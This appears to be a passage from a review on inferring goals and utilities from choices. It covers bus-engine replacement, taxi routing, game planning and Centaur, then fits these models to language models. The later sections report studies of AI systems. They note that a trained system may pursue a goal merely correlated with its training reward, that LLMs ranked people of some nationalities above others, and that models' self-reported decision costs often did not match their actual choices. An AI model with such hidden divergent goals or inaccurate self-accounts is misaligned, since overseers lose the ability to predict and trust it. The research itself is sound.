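Researchers who build both the model and the stimuli may miss better explanations. In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) gave much of this work to AI agents. Their system, Auto-Psych, starts with published theories written as probabilistic programs. It chooses the stimuli for which these theories' predictions differ most, runs the experiment online, looks for patterns that the best theory does not explain, and writes new programs to explain them. It scores each program by how well it predicts responses that were not used to fit it.

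One of its three topics, the reference game, involves reasoning about another mind. In a typical example, a participant sees a blue square, a green square and a green circle, and decides which one a speaker means by "green". Most people choose the green square, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle". In the standard explanation, the Rational Speech Acts model, the speaker chooses words by a softmax over their utilities. A word's utility is the logarithm of the probability that a literal-minded listener would pick the intended object.

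At α = 1, a speaker who means the circle says "green" a third of the time, because "circle" is twice as likely to succeed, while one who means the green square says "green" half the time, because "square" is equally ambiguous. A listener who hears "green" should therefore choose the green square with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.33), or 60%. At α = 4, the probability rises to 89%.

Auto-Psych found models that predicted people's choices in reference games better than the published ones, including in a preregistered follow-up experiment. The same was true of its other topics, judgments about random coin flips and about number patterns. Given artificial data generated from a known theory, the system usually found a close match to that theory, so its successes aren't just due to flexible fitting. But its models can be complicated. The best one for coin flips has 17 group parameters and six more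 per participant, while the published models have at most seven in total.

This result shows that the published models leave out something predictable about how people interpret a speaker. It is still compatible with people treating speakers as approximately rational, since a better model could keep that assumption and add differences between individuals. Participants in the study also didn't have to infer a plan from a sequence of actions, and the study didn't test a general theory of mind, such as the one Chandra and colleagues find in memo.

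### Assuming rationality and being rational

In 2017, Baker and colleagues acknowledged that their model seems to conflict with well-known experiments in which people violate expected-utility theory. They suggested that people may plan efficiently when they walk to food, and correctly expect others to do the same, but wrongly expect efficient planning in situations where people plan badly. They argued that our surprise at such violations may be the best evidence that our intuitive theory of other minds assumes that people are rational.

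The argument has some force for puzzles about gambles, where many readers are surprised by their own answers. It is less convincing for everyday failings, since few people are surprised that Fred still smokes, and the judges in the donut-shop experiments readily explained a walk as giving in to temptation. People's intuitive theory of others' actions apparently allows for some systematic weaknesses as well as efficient planning.

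Observers might also explain others' actions by imagining what they would do in the other person's place, without using a general theory of rationality. The fits in the 2009 maze experiments are compatible with both this account and one in which observers do use such a theory. Baker and colleagues proposed distinguishing the two by measuring how observers themselves plan in a given setting, then testing whether inverting those measured policies predicts their judgments of others. If it does, observers who plan badly should misjudge other people in ways that match their own mistakes.

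## Tests against what people choose

Researchers need records of choices to test whether people choose as the model predicts, since people's judgments of animated figures can't show that. Economists were comparing such records with MDPs two decades before the alien maze experiments. Their standard example is one man's decisions about bus maintenance.

### A manager and his bus engines

Harold Zurcher ran maintenance at the city bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month he decided, for each bus, whether to keep repairing the engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) models these decisions as an MDP whose state is the mileage since the last replacement, in steps of 5,000 miles. Keeping the engine incurs that month's running costs, which rise with mileage and include the expected cost of breakdowns and lost passengers. Replacing it incurs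 a large one-off cost and resets the mileage to zero. The utility of each option also includes a Gumbel-distributed term that Zurcher knows and Rust doesn't, so the model predicts his choices with a softmax over the options' values and computes the value of each state with a log-sum-exp.

Economists call this kind of model dynamic discrete choice. To fit it, Rust's program starts with trial values for the costs, solves the MDP, and calculates the probability of every decision in the records. It then adjusts the values and repeats these steps until no further change makes the recorded decisions more probable.

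The records covered 104 buses and 8,156 monthly decisions. For the 37 oldest buses, Rust estimated that replacing an engine costs 10.08 units of utility and that monthly running costs rise by 0.0023 units for every 5,000 miles. Rust couldn't work out the dollar value of a unit from choices alone, but a replacement cost $7,513 in the company's accounts. One unit is therefore worth about $746, and every 5,000 miles adds about $1.70 to monthly running costs. On this scale, the part of each option's utility that Rust couldn't observe has a standard deviation of about $960.

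Rust's estimates could also explain why Zurcher replaced engines in the newer buses about 57,600 miles earlier than in the older ones, although each replacement cost about 25% more. In the model, running costs in the newer buses rose by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles, more than twice as fast as in the older ones. But Rust inferred this difference from the same decisions it is supposed to explain, and had no maintenance bills to check it against.

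Rust then asked whether Zurcher looked ahead at all. A short-sighted manager would compare the cost of a new engine with this month's running costs only. The table compares the two versions for the older buses, with the short-sighted version's costs converted to dollars in the same way:

| | Looks ahead | Considers only this month |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in monthly costs per 5,000 miles | $1.70 | about $70 |
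| Extra monthly cost at 300,000 miles | about $100 | about $4,200 |
| Monthly chance of replacement at 450,000 miles | about 7% | over 20% |
| Log-likelihood of the records | −3,304.2 | −3,306.0 |

The last row gives only weak evidence for the forward-looking version. That version makes the records about 6.5 times as probable as the short-sighted version does, and the test of the short-sighted version has a p-value of 0.053. In *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, Ferrall (2021) rebuilt the data, classified ten of the monthly mileage changes differently, and got a p-value of 0.078. In the published version, Ferrall (2023) repeated all twelve of Rust's main estimates and all six tests, and found essentially the same p-values as the original.

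The dollar figures are more persuasive. It is hard to believe that an old engine cost $4,200 a month more to run than a new one when Zurcher could replace it for $7,513. He also told Rust that maintenance costs rise very slowly with mileage. When Rust asked him which curves best described his decisions, he picked the ones where the monthly chance of replacement levels off at 7 or 8%. So the case for the forward-looking model rests as much on outside knowledge as on its fit to the choices.

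The two versions make different predictions about what Zurcher would do if prices changed. At the actual price of parts, $4,343, they predict the same number of replacements. If that price halved, the short-sighted manager's chance of replacing an engine at 200,000 miles would rise from 0.8% to 7% a month. The forward-looking manager would respond much less, because he could delay a replacement and still pay the lower price later. Prices had hardly varied, so a regression of replacements on prices couldn't produce a reliable forecast, and the records can't show whether Rust's forecast is right.

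The model assumes that the unobserved part of utility is independent from month to month, so the previous month's decision should not improve the forecast once the mileage is known. This assumption failed a direct test for the newer buses (p = 0.004) but not for the older ones (p = 0.15). Rust suspected that there were lasting differences between buses that the mileage didn't capture.

The estimates seem fairly robust. *Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games* (2025) used the same data but let decisions come at random times, about once a month on average. It estimated the replacement cost at 9.64, close to Rust's 9.76 for all 104 buses together. It is less clear how far the result extends to other people. Rust chose Zurcher partly because Zurcher had over 20 years of experience and good reasons to decide well, whereas people in laboratory experiments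 often have little time to learn and little at stake.

### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modelled a larger decision problem than Zurcher's, which had two options and 90 possible mileages. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they modelled taxi drivers on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. They used GPS to record 25 drivers over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. After removing trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, they estimated the drivers' preferences from a fifth of the remaining trips and kept 7,403 for testing.

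Their method describes each route by 22 counts, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and gives each count a weight. A route's reward is the weighted sum. The weights come from feature matching, which requires the model's average counts to equal the drivers' average counts. Many distributions over routes satisfy this condition, so the method picks the one with the most entropy. In that distribution, the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its reward.

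Suppose three equally long routes to the airport have zero, one and two left turns. Drivers average 0.5 left turns a trip. With no penalty for left turns, the model predicts that drivers take each route a third of the time and average one left turn. The program raises the penalty per left turn until the predicted average falls to 0.5, which happens at 0.83. The model then predicts that drivers take the three routes 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6% of the time.

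Ziebart and colleagues gave each model the start and destination of the test trips and compared its most likely route with the real one:

| Model | Share of distance matched | Trips matched for at least 90% of their distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Softmax at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-margin model searches for weights that make the drivers' routes clearly better than all the alternatives, which works badly when drivers are inconsistent. The first row is a useful baseline because its only inferred preference is for speed. The best model improves on it by about six percentage points for distance and ten for trips. Rawat and Rust say the model correctly predicts nearly 80% of paths, but that figure is the share of distance. Barely half of the predicted routes were close to the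 real one from start to finish.

The last two rows compare two ways an agent might value its later choices, which the equations left open. The junction model values each turn as if the driver will take the best route afterwards. The maximum-entropy model is equivalent to using log-sum-exp values on roads, where the outcome of every turn is certain. Suppose three routes are equally good and two of them start along the same road. The junction model gives that road half the traffic and each of its two routes a quarter, while the maximum-entropy model gives every route a third. The maximum-entropy model fits the taxi data better, making a typical real route almost three times as probable. Even so, it gives that route a probability of only about 1 in 940, because a city offers many slightly different ways to make the same trip.

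In a companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), the same researchers predicted drivers' next turns and, from the first part of a trip, their destinations. These results are now mainly of historical interest. Rawat and Rust recount that Ziebart and colleagues replaced the method in 2010 with one based on causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices. The newer method avoids the excessive risk-taking caused by scoring whole paths when outcomes are uncertain. By 2024, Barnes and colleagues had fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

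### One likelihood, two purposes

Rust started from utility that the observer can't see, and Ziebart and colleagues started from entropy, but both arrived at the same likelihood. When values are computed with log-sum-exp, this likelihood is the product of the softmax probabilities of the observed choices. Rawat and Rust show why fitting it amounts to matching features. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to each weight is the feature's observed count minus its expected count under the model. At the best fit the slope is zero, so the counts match. Rust could have described his estimates as matching the average mileage and number of replacements in Zurcher's records.

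Economists and reinforcement-learning researchers fit rewards for different purposes. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts an "inference culture" in economics, where the aim is to understand the world, with a "control culture" in reinforcement learning, where the aim is to act in it. An economist wants to know how people would respond to a new tax, whereas an engineer may be satisfied with a car that drives well, even if its rewards aren't those of any human driver.

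An agent's good performance is therefore weak evidence that it models people accurately. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 study in which simulated racing drivers, rewarded for fast laps, matched human speed but handled the controls quite differently. Lap time was a good enough goal for winning races, but it left out something human drivers care about or some limit on what they can do.

Both traditions also usually assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Professional tennis offers a way to test this, because a server clearly wants to win the game. Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong (2025) took that goal as known and estimated what servers believe about how serve direction affects their chances. They concluded that servers play suboptimally because of distorted beliefs, which they could not have found if they had also had to infer the servers' utilities.

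### How far ahead players look

Zurcher's problem was small enough for a computer to solve exactly, but full lookahead is impossible in most games. In one version of four-in-a-row, two players take turns placing pieces on a board with 4 rows and 9 columns until one of them has four in a line. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* reports that this game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions.

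In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden and colleagues modelled people's moves in this game with a limited search. The model first gives a position a rough value based on visible patterns, such as three pieces in a row with an open end. It then selects a promising line of play, generates the possible next moves, values the resulting positions and updates its estimates for the earlier ones. After each round the search may stop, with a probability that determines how deep it tends to go. As the paper's title indicates, experienced players plan further ahead.

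*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* uses the same data to build a model of expert play. After hours of practice, people's moves correspond on average to 636 rounds of search, or a depth of about five moves. The paper contrasts this model with one of people new to a game, which searches less deeply and evaluates positions more simply. In both models, players lack full lookahead but still try to win, preferring moves with higher estimated value.

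It may also be wrong to assume that a person's lookahead is fixed. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people planned routes to collect gems in problems that required looking between one and eight steps ahead. The researchers compared the gems people collected before they first turned back with the choices of eight planners, each with a different lookahead. In each of the eight groups of problems, the best-fitting planner was usually the one that looked exactly as far ahead as the problem required. An observer who measured someone's lookahead on an easy problem and assumed the same limit on a hard one would therefore underestimate how far ahead that person could plan.

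### What people leave out of a plan

People can also save effort by ignoring parts of a situation, as the simulated drivers did when they overlooked ice. Value-guided construal, the theory behind those drivers, comes from Ho and colleagues (2022). It scores each simplified picture of a situation, or construal, by the utility of the resulting plan in the real situation, minus a penalty for each object in the picture.

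Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the idea with a driver who wants to overtake a slow car while another car is in the passing lane and a third is parked by the road. Suppose overtaking safely has a utility of 10, a plan that ignores the car in the passing lane has an expected utility of only 2 because of the risk of a crash, and keeping each object in mind subtracts 1. Considering only the slow car is then worth 2 − 1 = 1. Adding the car in the passing lane raises this to 10 − 2 = 8, but adding the parked car as well lowers it to 10 − 3 = 7, so the driver does best to ignore the parked car.

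To test this, Ho and colleagues had people plan routes through mazes and then asked how aware they had been of each obstacle. People reported more awareness of the obstacles that a good construal would include, and remembered them better. These data are more informative than routes alone, because someone who ignores an irrelevant obstacle will usually take the same route as someone who considers it. But a planner who gives full attention to every obstacle would have no reason to remember some better than others.

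However, the formula identifies which simplification is worth having but doesn't explain how people find it with little computation. To work out that the parked car doesn't matter, the driver seemingly has to consider it first. Experience may be part of the answer. Banerjee and colleagues cite later work in which learned habits and the way visual attention spreads across a scene also affect what people include.

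### Errors that repeat

Softmax models each mistake as independent of earlier ones. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) object that real people tend to repeat their mistakes. In their example, a person can walk to work by three routes and takes route A for four days, although route B is the best. If the rewards are known and fixed, softmax still predicts route B for the fifth day with the same confidence as on the first.

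They fix this by applying the exponential formula to whole policies instead of single choices, as Tolpin's program later did. This gives each policy a prior probability, which the observer updates by Bayes' rule as the person acts.

Two models can agree about a single choice and still differ greatly about repeated ones. Take a simplified case with two routes, where the better route is worth 1 more than the other and α = 1. Softmax gives the worse route a probability of 27% every day, so the probability of taking it four days in a row is about 0.5%. Suppose instead that each person has a stable probability q of taking the worse route, with a prior for q proportional to exp(−3.2q). The average of q is again 27%, so the models agree about the first day. But the probability of taking the worse route four days in a row is now about 5%, and after those four days the probability of taking it on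 the fifth is 75%.

Most tasks have too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes the current state and a string of random numbers and returns action probabilities. Each string corresponds to one policy. Training favours policies that earn high reward and differ from one another. To predict a person's behaviour, the program infers which strings fit that person's actions so far.

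They tested the method on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup together. In some kitchens, ordinary softmax predicted people's actions no better than chance. The new model was far better, and about as accurate as a network trained on much more human data from the same task. It adapted to each player during a single game of less than three minutes. An AI cook that used the new model was also a better partner for a simulated human than an AI cook that used softmax.

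The assumption of independent errors failed here, but the comparison depends on the rewards being fixed. A softmax observer who could revise the rewards would soon predict route A too, by concluding that the person likes it. That conclusion would predict the same walk well but might predict other choices badly. If the person takes route A out of habit, closing it for a week might end the habit, whereas someone who likes the route should return when it reopens. Treating the repeated errors as errors is reasonable in Overcooked, where the goal is explicit, but in daily life it is often unclear what people are trying to do.

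Laidlaw and Dragan also assume that people are close to optimal most of the time. Their method would not help much with someone like Fred the smoker, whose policy is, by his own standards, much worse than others he could follow.

### Predicting choices without utilities

If a model has to include habits, inattention and short lookahead, it is unclear why it also needs utilities. The alternative is to train a flexible model to predict behaviour from records of past behaviour. Engineers call this imitation learning and have used it to predict how drivers and pedestrians move. It doesn't assume that people are rational, so their biases don't violate its assumptions.

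Centaur, which Binz, Schulz and colleagues presented in 2025, applies this approach to a wide range of psychology experiments. They further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on text records of more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of people outside the training data better than specialised cognitive models did. It also did well on some experiments with a new cover story or an altered structure. The expected-utility models in this section each cover a much narrower range of experiments, because each needs its own states, actions and rewards.

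Critics questioned whether Centaur captures how people think. Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall hundreds of digits in a memory test where people manage about seven. More generally, a model given someone's earlier choices can score well by predicting more of the same without using the task description, as the example of the two routes shows. Researchers can check for this by changing the payoffs in the description while keeping the earlier choices the same. If the model represents a person who cares about payoffs, its prediction should change.

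Direct predictors are also useful for developing theories. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* trains neural networks on a very large set of four-in-a-row games to estimate a noise ceiling, the best prediction any model could achieve. Some of the variation in people's moves is random, so no theory needs to explain all of it. If a network predicts moves better than the search model, the search model is missing a regularity, which researchers can look for in the positions where the two disagree most.

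### New circumstances

Within a single task with plenty of data, direct prediction is hard to outperform. In Overcooked, the policy model only matched imitation, though it needed much less data. The case for inferring utilities is stronger when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust describe a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk from demonstrations. When researchers disabled two of its legs, a version trained to imitate the demonstrations failed completely, but a version that had inferred a reward from them could use that reward to learn a new way of crawling.

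The best comparable evidence about people comes from a field experiment in Mexico, where families in some villages received a subsidy for keeping their children in school. Todd and Wolpin (2006) estimated a dynamic choice model from families who had received no subsidy, and used it to predict how the subsidy would change behaviour. Rawat and Rust report that the predictions were accurate. A purely behavioural model trained on the same families would have had no examples of a subsidy to learn from. The choice model could still make a forecast because families who send a child to school give up the child's wages, and a subsidy offsets part of that loss.

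Rawat and Rust also cite a 2026 study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of people who read serialised fiction online. Its model passed a similar test, using rewards that neural networks estimated directly from the text of the chapters. Flexible learning can therefore be combined with utilities, by using a network to estimate what readers value and an MDP to predict how they would respond to a new price.

Such tests are stronger evidence for a model than a good fit, but they cover only certain kinds of change. The Mexican forecast depended on families trading off money and schooling in a stable way, but not on their planning perfectly or paying attention to everything. So a model can pass such a test and still be wrong about how people reach their decisions.

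*On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) divides a model of behaviour into the task, the agent and the data. The agent part contains beliefs, values and a rule for choosing the best option. The data part allows the observed action to differ from the agent's decision, as when someone presses the wrong key. This separates such slips from randomness in the decision itself, whereas a single softmax rule combines the two.

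Ostwald and colleagues compared several versions of such agents with human data from two simple experiments. In one, people judged which of two striped patterns had the stronger contrast, and in the other they learned by trial and error which of two options paid off more often. For the learning task, they proved that two apparently different agents are equivalent: one that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and one that moves its estimate towards each new result by a fraction that shrinks with experience.

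Two different procedures can lead to the same choices, as the example of a single option with an unknown payoff rate shows. Suppose someone starts out thinking that all rates are equally likely. After n results, of which k were payoffs, Bayes' rule gives an average estimate of (k + 1)/(n + 2). The next result, r, is 1 for a payoff and 0 otherwise, and it moves the estimate m to m + (r − m)/(n + 3). Someone who applied this small correction without any notion of probability would make the same choices as a Bayesian. To find out which procedure people use, a psychologist would have to change the task or measure something other than choices, such as how long people take to decide.

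## Fitting the model to AI systems

Researchers can put an AI system through the same choice a thousand times with a single detail changed, which a psychologist can't do with a person. They can also inspect the system's internal workings. If they trained it, they know what reward they used. But the system may be pursuing something else that was correlated with that reward in training, so they still have to infer its goals from its behaviour.

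### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns the softmax model into a measure of how far a system behaves as if it has a goal. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Given a utility function, the measure finds the α at which a softmax agent best predicts the system's actions. The score is the average log-probability that this agent gives to the actions, minus the log-probability that random choice gives them.

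In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes to it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting agent has α = ln 2 and also goes to the cheese 80% of the time. It gives the mouse's moves an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for random choice, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two actions. These scores mean that the best-fitting agent gives each move, on geometric average, about 1.2 times the probability that random choice does for the first mouse, and 2 times for the second.

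The measure also allows negative values of α, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 too. The score therefore shows that cheese affects the mouse's behaviour, and the sign of α shows whether the mouse seeks or avoids it.

A perfect agent can score low if its goal is easy to achieve. Suppose a mouse can go in four directions, two of which lead to cheese, and it always takes the shorter route to cheese. If the utility function counts all cheese equally, the best softmax agent splits its choices between the two directions, and the mouse scores ln 2, or 0.69. If only the nearer cheese counts, the mouse scores ln 4, or 1.39. MacDermott and colleagues found the same pattern in a small grid world where wind blows the agent towards a cliff. As they widened the goal from one square to four, the optimal policy's score for the true reward fell. When a neural network searched for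 the best-fitting utility function instead, the score stayed high, because the policy headed for the nearest goal squares.

A good fit to the training reward therefore doesn't rule out a different goal that fits as well or better. Suppose the cheese was always next to a lamp during training. A mouse that seeks lamps and a mouse that seeks cheese would both score 0.69 for cheese, and we could tell them apart only by moving the lamp. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score applies only to the situations where they observe the system. They also don't let the utility function depend on the system's own actions, because otherwise any consistent behaviour would get a perfect score.

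A poor fit is ambiguous too, because the system may have the goal but lack the ability to reach it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work by Everitt and colleagues (2025) allows for this by measuring goal-directedness relative to the system's capabilities. In language models, that measure turned out to be distinct from performance.

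Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight language model from OpenAI. They gave it text maps of grid worlds and asked it to move to a goal square. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a map made no significant difference. This is roughly what we would expect of an agent that pursues the goal but plans imperfectly.

The language model was also drawn to keys it didn't need. When it needed a key to open a door on its route, it solved every maze. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. Where two paths were equally short and one passed through a useless key, it collected the key 67% of the time. A utility for reaching the goal doesn't explain this attraction. We could model it as having a small utility for keys, or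 as wrongly expecting to need one, since such puzzles usually require the key. Telling it that the key opens nothing might show which explanation is right.

### Sampling temperature is not α

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and picks each token with probability proportional to exp(logit / temperature), where the user chooses the sampling temperature. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this rule is mathematically the same as the random-utility model, with logits as utilities and temperature as the size of the noise.

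If a language model's logits for answers "A" and "B" are 2 and 1, it answers "A" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. An observer who saw only the answers and held the utilities fixed would infer that α had doubled, although only the temperature had changed.

The two quantities match this closely only when the answer is a single token and the researcher treats the logits as utilities. In most of the studies below, the utilities come from the researcher's model of the task, for example, the number of game tokens a player wins. In those studies, α also reflects poor planning and any motives the researcher left out.

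Reasoning in writing before answering further weakens the connection between the sampling temperature and α. Arghal and colleagues found that once GPT-OSS-20B has finished reasoning, the probability of its chosen action is close to 1. Nearly all the randomness therefore comes from the reasoning text, so we can't work out α from the sampling temperature.

### Ranking outcomes and working for them

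In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty and receiving a horse. They fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a normally distributed utility and predicts that the language model chooses the outcome with the higher draw. If two average utilities differ by 1 and each utility has a standard deviation of 1, the language model chooses the outcome with the higher average 76% of the time, compared with 73% under softmax at α = 1. The choices formed coherent rankings, some of which the developers had probably not intended. For instance, language models valued people of some nationalities above others.

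These rankings would be more worrying if language models acted on them without being asked to rank anything. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven language models. Each one chose between outcomes in four domains. In three of them, the outcomes were numbers of lives saved, by religion, animal species or country. In the fourth, they were policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of language model and domain.

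The language models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt promised that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. For each pair of entries, one prompt offered an outcome from the top third of the language model's own ranking and the other offered one from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the entries without seeing what the prompts had promised. The table compares the results with those for other changes to the prompt:

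| Difference between the prompts | How often the first version won | Clear improvements, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Appeal to try hard, or no appeal | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |
| Harmful outcome, or none | 40.5% | – |

The last column counts combinations of language model and task. The result for appeals shows that the language models could write better and that the judges could recognise the improvement. The last row shows that a promised outcome can affect quality. However, the researchers had chosen causes that developers had probably trained the language models to reject, so trained caution could explain the poorer writing.

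An agent with genuine utilities might also have worked equally hard for both prizes. Suppose extra effort raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points and lowers utility by 0.5. The effort is then worthwhile for any prize with a utility above 2.5, so prizes of 5 and 10 should lead to the same effort. Even low-ranked outcomes could have justified the effort, since many of them saved lives. But a prize should then work better than no prize, and Zhou and Ackerman found that even highly ranked outcomes did not. Alternatively, the language models may not have believed the promise.

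Preferences may matter more when the answer itself determines the outcome. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which language models' preferences predicted their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance.

### Questionnaires and games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared questionnaires with games in which several motives compete. It tested three open-weight language models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played with a scripted partner whose rule was stated in the prompt. In each of up to five rounds, both players received ten tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10.

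In the public goods game, the number is a contribution. Each contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but, when both players have the same rate of return, more than one to the two players together. In the collective-risk game, the players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contribution falls below a threshold. In the common-pool game, the number is the effort a player puts into harvesting a shared stock, which can regrow or collapse. Choices can also change an environmental score that doesn't add to anyone's earnings.

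The researchers' Preference-Behavior Model gives an outcome this utility:

U = [m × ((1 − s) × own + s × partner) − q × |own − partner| + e × environment] / 10

Here "own" and "partner" are the two players' earnings. The weights on money, equality and the environment are m, q and e, with m + |q| + e = 1. Altruism, s, is the partner's share of the weight on money. Suppose a contributed token returns 0.7 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner. If only money matters, each token changes the contributor's weighted total by −0.3 × (1 − s) + 0.8 × s. In the last round, a player should therefore contribute everything if s is above about 0.27 and nothing if it is lower.

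The choice rule allows for several kinds of imperfection:

P(x) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P_full(x) + ω × P_one(x)] + ε/11

P_full is a softmax over values that include all remaining rounds, with later rounds discounted. P_one is a softmax over the gains from the current round alone, and ω is the probability that the player considers only that round. Both include a bonus or penalty for repeating the previous action. With probability ε, the player lapses and picks one of the eleven numbers at random.

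In a simplified case with two options, suppose a player who plans ahead would contribute 90% of the time and one who doesn't would contribute 10%. If ω = 0.25 and ε = 0.05, the probability of contributing is 0.95 × (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) + 0.025, or 69%. An observer who ignored short-sighted planning and lapses might take the other 31% as a sign of selfishness. Abels and colleagues therefore used Bayes' rule to estimate the weights and the imperfections jointly. They sampled the language models' answers at a temperature of 0.6 and estimated α separately.

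Each language model also completed fifteen questionnaire tasks, such as dividing tokens with a passive recipient or giving some to an environmental cause. Without instructions about what to value, all three language models weighted their own and the recipient's earnings about equally in the questionnaires. In the games, their altruism was close to zero. They also put less weight on the environment in the games, by an amount that depended on the game and the language model.

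Poor planning doesn't fully explain the gap, because the language models earned more for themselves than the questionnaire fits predicted even in the final round, when there is nothing left to plan for. The researchers suggest that a questionnaire isolates one trade-off, whereas several goals compete in a game. The framing may also matter, since a prompt that describes a game and discloses the partner's rule could imply that the aim is to win and that the partner is only a program, but the study didn't test this.

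The researchers then gave the language models 24 personas, such as someone who cares only about the environment or someone who values both equality and their own earnings. For the 23 personas with definite target weights, the correlation between intended and estimated weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the questionnaires.

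These correlations depend partly on extreme personas, which are easy to tell apart. Personas with intended money weights of one third and one half had almost the same average estimates in the games, 0.47 and 0.48. The purely environmental persona, whose intended environmental weight was 1, had estimates of 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool game. In that game, restraint can protect both the stock and a player's earnings, so it may be hard to tell from a player's choices which of the two they value.

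The full model predicted held-out choices better than an optimal planner with the intended weights. It also did better than a version that kept the intended weights but fitted all the imperfections, with significant differences on all six measures of prediction in every game. Estimating the weights while assuming near-perfect planning also gave worse predictions than the full model. Fitting the weights and fitting the imperfections therefore both improve prediction, although Abels and colleagues note that fitting them together may not separate them uniquely.

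Parameters estimated in one game also helped predict choices in another. They usually predicted the most likely choice at least as well as an optimal planner given the intended weights. Accuracy improved in every transfer to the collective-risk game, but fell slightly for Qwen in transfers to the common-pool game and for Muse in transfers from the common-pool game to the public goods game. The collective-risk game was the best source of parameters for predicting the other two. Predictions of overall earnings and environmental results were less reliable, and they were worse than the planner's in every transfer from the common-pool game to the public goods game.

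The planner is a weak benchmark for predicted probabilities, because it assigns almost all the probability to one choice each time and so incurs a huge penalty when it is wrong. The researchers also transferred the noise, habits and planning limits along with the weights, so better predictions don't show how much the weights contributed. Comparing the weights themselves gives more direct evidence. Across personas, estimates from two games generally correlated about as strongly with each other as with the intended weights. But the prompt for every game included the same persona description, so the agreement could come from the AI following the same instructions.

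### Medical decisions and portfolios

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied choices with uncertain outcomes. Language models read a patient's details and then diagnosed a disease, ruled it out or deferred the decision. Suppose the loss is 10 for a missed disease, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a deferral. If the probability of disease is 20%, the expected loss is 2 for ruling it out, 0.8 for diagnosing it and 0.5 for deferring, so deferring is best.

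The researchers worked backwards. They asked for the probability and the decision in separate prompts, then used softmax to find the costs that made the decisions most likely. They fixed α at 1, so only the ratios between the costs are meaningful. They also asked each language model what costs it would use. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the best action under each set of costs, across four medical tasks:

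| Language model | Fitted costs | Self-reported costs | Fitted costs, own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82% | 24% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75% | 58% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 55% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 41% | 95% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to match these decisions. In some conditions the language models almost always deferred, so always deferring would also have matched their decisions well. Even so, the self-reported costs for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning match fewer decisions than picking one of the three actions at random would on average.

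A harder test is to predict what happens when the prompt changes. Yamin and colleagues told the language models to use particular costs and predicted the benefit by replacing the fitted costs with the requested ones. Predicted and actual benefits had a correlation of 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.91 with costs fitted to the new decisions, but those costs already contain information about the behaviour being predicted.

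The prediction failed when the prompt supplied the true probability of disease instead. If a language model's utilities were stable, better information should have changed only its beliefs. Predicted and actual benefits had a correlation of −0.26, and the language models acted as if deferring now had lower utility. Stating the probability seems to have changed the models' apparent utilities as well as their beliefs.

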